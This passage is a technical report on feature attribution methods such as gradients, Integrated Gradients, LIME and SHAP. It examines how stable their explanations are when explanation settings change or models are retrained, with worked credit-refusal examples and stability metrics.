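# Stability of feature attributions under small changes to the model and to the explanation method

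## What a feature attribution computes and what it depends on

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's outputs. A credit model's features might be income, card balances and late payments, while an image classifier's are usually pixels. Engineers use attributions to find bugs in trained networks and to check whether a classifier relies on the object in a photograph or on the background. Lenders use them to find reasons for a refusal. The procedure that produces the scores is called an explanation method. Dozens exist, and the best-known ones date from 2013 to 2017.

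They all fit one notation. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of how explanation methods react to their settings, write an attribution as

$$a = A(f, x, H)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $H$ is the set of settings of the explanation method, such as sample counts, reference values, patch sizes and random seeds. The model has parameters $\theta$, the weights it learned in training, so $f$ is shorthand for $f_\theta$. Most methods need $f$ to return a single number. With a classifier that has a thousand classes, someone must first pick the class to explain and decide whether to work with its probability or its log-odds. That choice counts here as part of $f$.

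### Methods that use the gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the input:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score for feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. The method has no settings. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to deep image classifiers, where one backward pass through the network gives a score for every pixel.

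A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this product is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total, which is the main argument for it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. If zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background will never show up on the map, even if the classifier recognises it.

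Gradients can also miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Smilkov's group tracked the partial derivatives with respect to one pixel along a short path between two images that look the same to a person, and the derivatives still fluctuated sharply.

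Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad's settings are the noise level $\sigma$, the number of samples $n$, and the random seed used to draw the noise. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to tune against, so they judged the results by eye. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values looked best, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. Similar values are still in use. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used 5 to 20 percent noise and about 50 samples.

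Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions by integrating gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of signal, often a black image.

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over $m$ steps approximates the integral, so the user chooses both the baseline $x'$ and $m$. Between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Adding steps only reduces the numerical error, while changing the baseline changes the integral itself.

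### Methods that remove features

Occlusion needs no gradient. It replaces a part $R$ of the input with some neutral value $r$ and records how far the output falls:

$$A_R = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_R = r)$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square patch across photographs and tracked the probability of the correct class. Covering the face of a Pomeranian made the probability of "pomeranian" drop. The method's settings are the patch size, the distance it moves at each step and the fill-in value. In an appendix, *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares patches from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and selects 35×35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. With tabular data, the patch is usually a single column.

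LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a small linear model to the behaviour of $f$ near $x$. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image, the method first cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, known as superpixels. It then greys out random subsets of them, runs the model on each altered image $z$, and fits a regression in which images closer to the original carry more weight:

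$$\min_{w_0,\, w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is a vector of ones and zeros that records which parts are still present, $D$ is a distance, and the fitted weights $w$ are the attribution. The settings are the number of samples, the kernel width $\sigma$, the distance, the number $K$ of features to keep, the way of cutting up the image, the fill-in value and the random seed. The implementation in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) uses 1,000 samples, a kernel width of 0.25, cosine distance and a penalty of 1 on the regression, and the routine that cuts up the image takes three more numbers.

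Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's choices of kernel and penalty are heuristic, and turned to cooperative game theory for a principled alternative. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

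$$A_i = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If we reveal the features one at a time, feature $i$'s score is the average change in the output when we reveal it, taken over all possible orders. The scores add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the actual output and the output when no features are known. Lundberg and Lee named this framework SHAP and proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

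The proof takes $v$ as given, though, and most models cannot run with features missing, so computing $v$ requires choosing values to replace the missing features. These can be a fixed baseline, values from the feature's overall distribution, or values from its distribution given the features that remain. Both this choice and the reference data behind it are settings. The formula also runs over every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets, so general-purpose versions such as Kernel SHAP (a LIME-style regression with a particular kernel) sample subsets, which adds a sample count and a seed to the settings. Tree models are an exception, because the algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) computes their exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

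In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) write both occlusion and Shapley values as weighted sums of the model's outputs on different subsets of features. Occluding one feature at a time uses only the full input and the inputs with one feature removed, while Shapley values use every subset.

### One function, several answers

As an example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 2 at the input $(2, 1)$. We use zero wherever a method needs a baseline or a fill-in value.

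| Method | Scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ | What a score measures | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | Change in output per unit of a tiny change in the feature | None |
| SmoothGrad | (1, 2) on average | The same rate, averaged over the neighbourhood of $x$ | Noise level, sample count, seed |
| Gradient × input | (2, 2) | Drop in output on moving the feature to zero, if the slope stayed constant | None |
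| Occlusion | (2, 2) | Actual drop in output when this feature alone goes to zero | Fill-in value, patch size, spacing |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 1) | The feature's share of $f(x) - f(x')$ along a straight line | Baseline, number of steps |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | The feature's share of $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, averaged over orders | Fill-in rule, reference data, sample count, seed |
| LIME | From (1, 1) to (2, 2) | Slope of the best local linear fit | Sample count, kernel width, distance, $K$, segmentation, fill-in value, seed |

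The gradient of the product is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(1, 2)$ at this input. Adding noise to the input leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the gradient is linear in $x$. Setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so occlusion gives each feature the full 2. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added changes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second raises the output from 0 to 2. Each feature is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 1. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 1, because along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ the slope in $x_1$ averages ½ over a distance of 2, and the slope in $x_2$ averages 1 over a distance of 1.

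LIME's scores depend on its kernel. Suppose the fit uses all four on/off combinations with no penalty, and $D$ is the ordinary distance between on/off vectors. Each feature then gets the score $2/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. A very wide kernel weights the four combinations equally and gives $(1, 1)$, like Shapley values. A very narrow one uses only single removals and gives $(2, 2)$, like occlusion. At $\sigma = 1$ the scores are about 1.46 each.

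These answers are all correct, but they answer different questions. The gradient shows which feature has more effect when nudged, and it ranks $x_2$ first. Occlusion shows what would happen if $x_1$ were zero, but its scores add up to 4 when the output is only 2. Making the scores add up to the output requires splitting the joint effect, and there is more than one way to split it. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the product but differ on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. At the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$, with all the credit going to the smaller variable, and Shapley values give $(½, ½)$. Sundararajan's group, which proposed Integrated Gradients, conceded that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

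### Scores for one prediction and scores for the whole model

Everything so far is local: the scores explain one output for one input. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) distinguishes this from global importance, which describes a model's behaviour over an entire dataset. The usual way from one to the other is to average. With $N$ inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $i$ is

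$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big|A_i(f, x^{(k)}, H)\big|$$

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. An applicant whose card utilisation (the share of available credit in use) is exactly average therefore gets a score of zero for utilisation, however large the weight and however high the feature ranks globally. Without the absolute value in $I_i$, the positive and negative scores from this formula would cancel.

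Averaging can also hide changes in individual explanations. If retraining raises a feature's score for half the applicants and lowers it by a similar amount for the other half, $I_i$ may hardly change even though every applicant's explanation does.

### Two things that can change while the input stays the same

With $x$ fixed, an attribution $A(f_\theta, x, H)$ can change if either $H$ or $\theta$ changes. Changes to $H$ include a new sampling seed for LIME, a larger occlusion patch or a different baseline. Fine-tuning the model on new data, or retraining it from another random starting point, changes $\theta$. LIME's sampling seed is therefore part of $H$, while a training seed affects the attribution through $\theta$.

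Two networks with different weights $\theta$ can compute the same function. Sundararajan's group argued that such networks should get the same attribution, a requirement they called implementation invariance. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as meeting it too, and Lin and colleagues show that it holds for removal-based methods in general. For all of these methods, new weights change the attribution only if they change the function. The attribution at $x$ can still change when the prediction at $x$ does not. For example, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the product $x_1 x_2$ both return 2 at $(2, 1)$, but with a zero baseline their Shapley values are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ respectively.

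This does the most obvious damage in consumer credit. A US lender that refuses an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but that a final rule in 2026 left the duty to give notice in place. They also examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

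That procedure has the same problem as the product $x_1 x_2$. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between history and utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Occlusion would give history and utilisation 4 each, so the notice would list those instead. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor. Occlusion fails in a different case, when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Removing one leaves the penalty in place, so occlusion attributes nothing to either factor.

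A lender can also change the reported reason for a decision without changing the model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant whose leading factor changes from delinquency to revolving credit when the comparison group changes.

Suppose the lender keeps the method and all its settings but retrains the model, as lenders routinely do. The model is linear, and the applicant is two units worse than the reference profile on both late payments and utilisation. The old weights are 0.52 for late payments and 0.48 for utilisation, so the contributions are 1.04 and 0.96, and the main reason for refusal is late payments. Retraining changes the weights to 0.48 and 0.52. The total is still 2.00 and the lender still refuses the applicant, but the main reason is now utilisation.

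Real models do shift like this, at least in part of the ranking. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally good, with an area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from the rest) between 0.774 and 0.781. They ranked the 79 features in each model by the sum of their absolute SHAP values, which gives the same order as the mean. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Features near the bottom also hardly moved. Ranks in the middle varied much more, and one repayment-status feature took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. These are global ranks, so we can't tell from them how many applicants' main reason would change. The stable top of the list doesn't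 reassure me much, because two factors that are far apart on average can be nearly tied for a particular person.

The order matters a good deal to that person. An applicant told that the main problem was card utilisation can pay down the balance before applying again, but one told that it was late payments can do little except wait. If the lender changes its model, an applicant who comes back a month later with the same record may be refused again for a different main reason. Both notices may be accurate for the model in use at the time, but the applicant will probably conclude that the lender made up one of the reasons.

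## What it means for an attribution to be stable, and how stability is measured

The applicant's two refusal notices gave different main reasons because the lender had retrained its model. Researchers would call that attribution unstable, but they also use "unstable" for several other properties, and an attribution can have one of these without the others.

### Four properties with one name

In the notation $A(f_\theta, x, H)$, *stability to settings* means that the attribution hardly changes when only $H$ changes slightly, and *stability to model changes* means that it hardly changes when only $\theta$ changes slightly. Bansal and colleagues examined stability to settings in their SAM study.

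*Input robustness* holds the model and the settings fixed and changes the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, give the usual measure, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018:

$$\max_{x' \in N(x),\; \hat y(x') = \hat y(x)} \frac{\lVert A(f,x,H) - A(f,x',H)\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

Here $N(x)$ is a set of inputs close to $x$, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The ratio is large if some tiny change to the input keeps the predicted class the same but alters the attribution a lot.

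The remaining property is quite different. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start from a set of selected features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest scores. They blank out everything else and record which class the model predicts. The selection is *hard-stable* with radius $r$ if the model predicts that same class whenever up to $r$ more features are put back. *Soft stability* is the share of such additions that leave the class alone:

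$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

The vector $\alpha$ has a one for each selected feature and a zero for each blanked one, and $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with the blanks applied. $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every selection that includes all of $\alpha$ and at most $r$ further features, and $\cong$ means "same predicted class". Hard stability is the case $\tau_r = 1$. In one example, LIME selects patches from a photograph of a loggerhead turtle that are enough for the model to recognise the turtle, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". There are usually too many possible additions to check, so Jin and colleagues sample them. Under their bound, 738 random additions are enough to estimate $\tau_r$ to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence for any model.

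This test involves only one attribution. LIME could select the same turtle patches in every run and fail the test each time. In another of their images, LIME and SHAP select largely the same patches, but the values of $\tau_r$ for the two selections are very different. It is reasonable to test whether the selected features determine the model's prediction, but the result doesn't show whether the applicant would get the same reasons twice.

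From here on, *stability* means only stability to settings and to model changes. The report still uses research on input robustness where relevant, because that research uses the same measures and contains some of the clearest arguments about when an attribution should change.

### Measuring the difference between two attributions

Let $a$ and $b$ be two attributions for the same input, each with $d$ scores. The most common measure is the ordinary distance between them, the L2 distance:

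$$\lVert a - b \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Spearman correlation uses only the order. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two attributions, by absolute score and without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Top-k agreement ignores everything below the first $k$ features. It is the share of the top $k$ that the two attributions have in common:

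$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

Sign agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined both measures after interviewing 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations. Twenty-one of them described the top features as "the most critical piece of information". Nineteen paid attention to the sign, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, because LIME's are regression coefficients and SHAP's are shares of a probability. Two runs of the same method have the same units, so L2 distance is meaningful there,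 although it may miss what the data scientists were looking for.

Some studies report Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two top-k sets share divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If top-k agreement is $t$, Jaccard similarity is $t/(2-t)$. For example, two top-3 sets that share two features have an agreement of 0.67 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.5.

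Interpreting an agreement score also requires knowing the level expected by chance, which is $k/d$ for two random lists of $k$ out of $d$ features. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in a dataset with only seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the agreement could not fall below 0.6.

For two particular features, the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs or models that put them in opposite order. If feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ with probability $p$ and there are no ties, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 18 percent at $p = 0.9$ and reaches its maximum of 50 percent at $p = 0.5$. When ties are possible, the flip rate depends on how they are counted. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) analyses a group of $m$ interchangeable features where each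 trained model gives one of them, at random, the highest score and the others equal scores. The flip rate for any two of them is $2/m^2$ if ties don't count as flips and ½ if a coin breaks each tie. With five features, these rates are 8 and 50 percent.

Images have a measure of their own, SSIM, short for structural similarity. It compares two maps window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

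Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores inside a window, $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Two maps have a high similarity when they have the same pattern in the same place. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) uses windows of 11×11 pixels and first rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which removes any difference in the overall size of the scores.

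These measures can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of attributions. The table has three invented pairs with six features each.

| Change | $a$ | $b$ | L2 distance | Spearman | Top-3 agreement | Top-3 sign agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-ties reversed | (53, 52, 51, 50, 49, 48) | (48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53) | 8.4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every score doubled | (60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10) | (120, 100, 80, 60, 40, 20) | 95.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
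| One sign reversed | (60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10) | (60, −50, 40, 30, 20, 10) | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

When the near-ties reverse, no score moves by more than 5, and the L2 distance is 7 percent of the length of either vector. But a refusal notice with three reasons would list three completely different ones. Doubling every score, as might happen if a retrained model became more confident, makes the distance eleven times as large but leaves the notice unchanged.

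These pairs are not enough to conclude that ranks are right and distances wrong. In the first pair, all six features matter about equally in both attributions, and a reader who saw the scores would learn the same thing from each. Only the rankings differ much. But notices and dashboards often show only the ranking, and then the reader cannot tell that the fourth feature scored nearly as high as the first.

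These measures also disagree on real attributions. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar altered ImageNet photographs and compared the maps from before and after. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, scored 0.89 on SSIM and 0.97 on Spearman correlation, but only 0.31 on Jaccard similarity for the 100 highest of about 150,000 scores. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71, 0.60 and 0.06 on the same measures. The benchmark rescales Spearman correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation, so the 0.60 for Integrated Gradients is only about 0.2 on the usual scale.

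### Separating the model's seed from the explainer's

When rerunning a whole pipeline changes an attribution, the change may come from the model or the explanation method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write an attribution as $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$ and separate the two sources by changing one seed while holding the other fixed. The model seed $s_m$ controls the randomness in training and model selection, and the explainer seed $s_e$ controls the randomness in SHAP. The explainer seed mainly determines which background rows SHAP uses to fill in missing features, by default 100 rows from the training data (50 for one dataset in an early version).

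The experiments used four datasets and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a plain neural network and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data). Each seed took five values, giving ten pairs of attributions per person.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Features | Seed behind more of the disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 988 | 16 | Model |
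| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 | Model |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious delinquency within two years | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer |

Hwang and colleagues judge whether a difference is large by comparing it with differences between randomly generated attributions. For L2 distance, they take two attributions that independently divide the same total among the features at random, with 60 to 80 percent going on average to a fixed top group. The threshold is the typical distance between two such attributions, at the low end of the range of parameters they tried. With eight features and their total of 0.4, the threshold is about 0.12. For rankings, they use the Mallows model, which randomly scrambles a shared central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^n$, where $n$ is the number of feature pairs ordered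 differently than in the central ranking and $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.5.

With the model fixed and at least 100 background rows, at most 0.2 percent of pairs of runs exceeded the L2 threshold in any configuration. The top three features changed far more often. With FT-Transformer, they differed in 49 percent of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, and in about 26 percent on German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background rows.

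The gap between 0.2 and 49 percent arises partly because the L2 threshold is harder to exceed. A pair counts as far apart in L2 only if it differs about as much as two independent random splits, whereas replacing one feature in the top three is enough to exceed the ranking threshold. The researchers also chose $q$ to match the variability they had observed, and they describe the baselines as reference points, not statistical tests.

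Their figures for the single top feature are more convincing because they need no threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs of SHAP on the same FT-Transformer gave different top features for the same person 43 percent of the time. For 68 percent of people, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. Two runs differed only 4 percent of the time on German Credit and 6 percent on Diabetes. A lender could therefore find SHAP's top feature fairly dependable on one credit dataset and too unstable to rely on in another.

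The study's opening example is an applicant from the German Credit data whom the model gave a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, savings status ranked anywhere from 1st to 4th and existing credits from 2nd to 11th, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is far from typical, since the median applicant in the same data had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. But the example shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Attribution scores for confident predictions changed less in absolute terms, but they were also smaller, so their order could still change easily.

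The small and large datasets probably differ because a few hundred training rows leave room for models that differ, while tens of thousands constrain the model more tightly, and SHAP still uses only 100 of them as background. Hwang and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish dataset size as the cause, and four datasets are hardly enough to do so. Their evidence about the background rows is more direct. Raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 on Give Me Some Credit cut the rate of top-three changes from 49 to 19 percent, and on Diabetes the changes almost disappeared when SHAP used the whole training set. On German Credit, using the whole training set still left a rate of 9 to 13 percent for most sampling methods, possibly because SHAP was sampling only 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 features.

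Choosing the background rows by clustering made the runs agree much more closely. In many configurations, however, it also moved the attributions further from those computed with the full training data, so the runs agreed partly because they shared the same error.

### How far down the ranking to trust

A lender that writes notices needs to know how many reasons it can safely list for a given applicant, and an average over a dataset won't tell it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, have a measure for this. They run each explainer 50 times per data point, estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's scores, and calculate how little two distributions overlap:

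$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. An explanation is *k-stable* for the largest $k$ at which the distributions of every two of the top $k$ features are at least a chosen distance apart (0.9 in the experiments).

For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z = \Delta/2\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 requires means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the two scores vary independently, they then come out in the wrong order in about 3 percent of runs, and the flip rate between two runs is about 6 percent. This standard seems sensible, though strict, for explanations that list reasons.

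Top-k agreement requires the user to fix $k$ in advance, whereas this approach finds a suitable cut-off for each explanation. The choice of cut-off can matter a lot. On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60 percent of cases, but its top four were clearly separated in only about 30 percent. A list of four would often have left out a feature that scored almost the same as one it included.

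Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual method called DiCE and a random baseline on four tabular datasets. With a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as large as LIME's for every data point on the cancellation and diabetes datasets, 96 percent of points on a phone-price dataset and 74 percent on a heart-disease dataset. On the first two datasets, SHAP returned practically the same scores every time. The changes that Hwang's team found seem to conflict with this result, but the two studies probably varied different things. Conti's team gave SHAP and LIME the same background data and apparently kept it fixed between runs, which leaves SHAP with almost no randomness when the sample of subsets is large enough.

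Conti and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the measure. A method that returns the same arbitrary scores every time gets a perfect result, and two features with the same average score can look well separated if one varies much more than the other. By their formula, a spread about twelve times as wide is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold, even though the order of the two features in each run is effectively random. The flip rate for these features would be 50 percent, so it is worth calculating it alongside the measure.

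### When the attribution ought to change

All these measures penalize any change in the attribution. That is mostly reasonable when only the settings change, because the model, the input and therefore the prediction stay the same. When the model or the input changes, the prediction may change, and then the attribution should change too. For Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the scores must add up to a given total. If that total changes by $\delta$, the L2 distance between the attributions is at least $|\delta|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

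Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore count only pairs of images for which the model predicts the same class. Averaged over models and datasets, about 35 percent of images kept their class after added noise and 31 percent after a 15-degree rotation, but only 1 percent after heavy JPEG compression and 0.1 percent after a 20-pixel shift. Without the filter, most comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions. The rates are low partly because they didn't fine-tune the classifiers for two of the three datasets. On ImageNet, which the models were trained on, 63 percent of images kept their class.

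The same filter makes sense for retrained models. If retraining turns an applicant's refusal into an approval, we shouldn't expect the reasons to stay the same. But the filter also removes the applicants near the cut-off, who may benefit most from an explanation, so reports of a stability score should include the share of cases the filter kept.

A model can process two inputs differently even when it predicts the same class for both. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on a toy dataset and moved some inputs slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but the network's internal representations of some moved inputs more closely resembled those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour does, and propose dividing the change in the attribution by the change in the network's internal representation or its output scores, instead of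 by the change in the input. In a simpler case, the object in a photograph is rotated by 15 degrees, and a good attribution map rotates with it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back, so a map gets a lower stability score for following the object.

Attributions should most clearly change when the model has come to rely on different features. Suppose a lender discovers that its linear model relies on applicants' postcodes and retrains it without them. Under the old model, an applicant scored 2.0 points worse than the reference profile: 1.2 from postcode, 0.5 from late payments and 0.3 from card utilisation. Under the new one, late payments contribute 1.2 and utilisation 0.8. The total is still 2.0 and the lender still refuses the applicant, so even a filter that required identical scores would keep this pair. The top feature has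 changed and the L2 distance between the attributions is about 1.5, which is large relative to the total, but both measures reflect a real change in the model. An explanation method that still ranked postcode first would have perfect top-feature stability, but it would give the applicant a reason the lender no longer uses and mislead an engineer checking whether the fix worked.

The two models differ on altered inputs. Setting the postcode to its reference value improves the old model's score by 1.2 but does not change the new model's score. Occlusion and Shapley values are calculated from outputs on such inputs, so agreement on the original input does not guarantee that the attributions agree. Hwang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own comparisons. Comparing internal representations helps less here than in the toy example, because the hidden units of two separately trained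 networks need not correspond.

By this standard, an exact attribution is correct for its model even if retraining changes it. Whether the change is a problem depends on what the attribution is for. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining what one model learned from explaining what models of that kind learn from the data. They call a ranking stable only if it is the same for every model. This suits the second purpose, but no single ranking could correctly describe both of the lender's models. A refusal notice serves the first purpose, so it has to give the reasons for the applicant's score under the model that produced it, even if another training seed would have led to different reasons. An analyst who uses the same attributions to learn what drives defaults has the second purpose, and should not believe any ordering that a new seed can reverse.

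## Changing the settings of the explanation method

An explanation method can give different attributions for the same prediction of the same model when its settings change. Whether the difference is an error depends on which setting changed.

Approximation settings, such as the number of samples in Kernel SHAP or the number of steps in Integrated Gradients, only control numerical error. As these numbers increase, the attribution converges to a single result, so if two runs disagree, at least one is inaccurate, and more computation removes the disagreement. Definitional settings, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients or the kernel width in LIME, change what the scores measure. Each value of a definitional setting has its own exact attribution, so more computation can't resolve a disagreement between attributions that use different values.

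| Method | Approximation settings | Definitional settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | Number of steps | Baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Sample count, seed | Noise level |
| Occlusion | Spacing of the patches | Patch size, fill-in value |
| LIME | Sample count, seed | Kernel width, distance, number of features kept, segmentation, fill-in value |
| Shapley values | Number of sampled subsets, seed | Fill-in rule, reference population |

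A seed has no value to raise, but its effect disappears as the sample count grows, so it counts as an approximation setting.

Changing SHAP's background rows can change either the quantity being estimated or the accuracy of the estimate. Hwang and colleagues treat the reference distribution as part of the definition of a Shapley value. If a lender wants to compare applicants with its whole training set, 100 randomly drawn rows approximate that set, and more rows improve the approximation. Using cluster centres instead changes the reference distribution. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, attributions based on cluster centres were three to eight times as far from the full-data attributions as those based on random rows.

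### How fast sampling error falls

Most sampling methods average $n$ random terms. If each term has standard deviation $s$, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Kernel SHAP fits a regression instead of taking a plain average, but the rate is the same. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that its estimate $\hat\phi_n$ approaches the exact value $\phi$ according to

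$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\phi_n - \phi) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, T)$$

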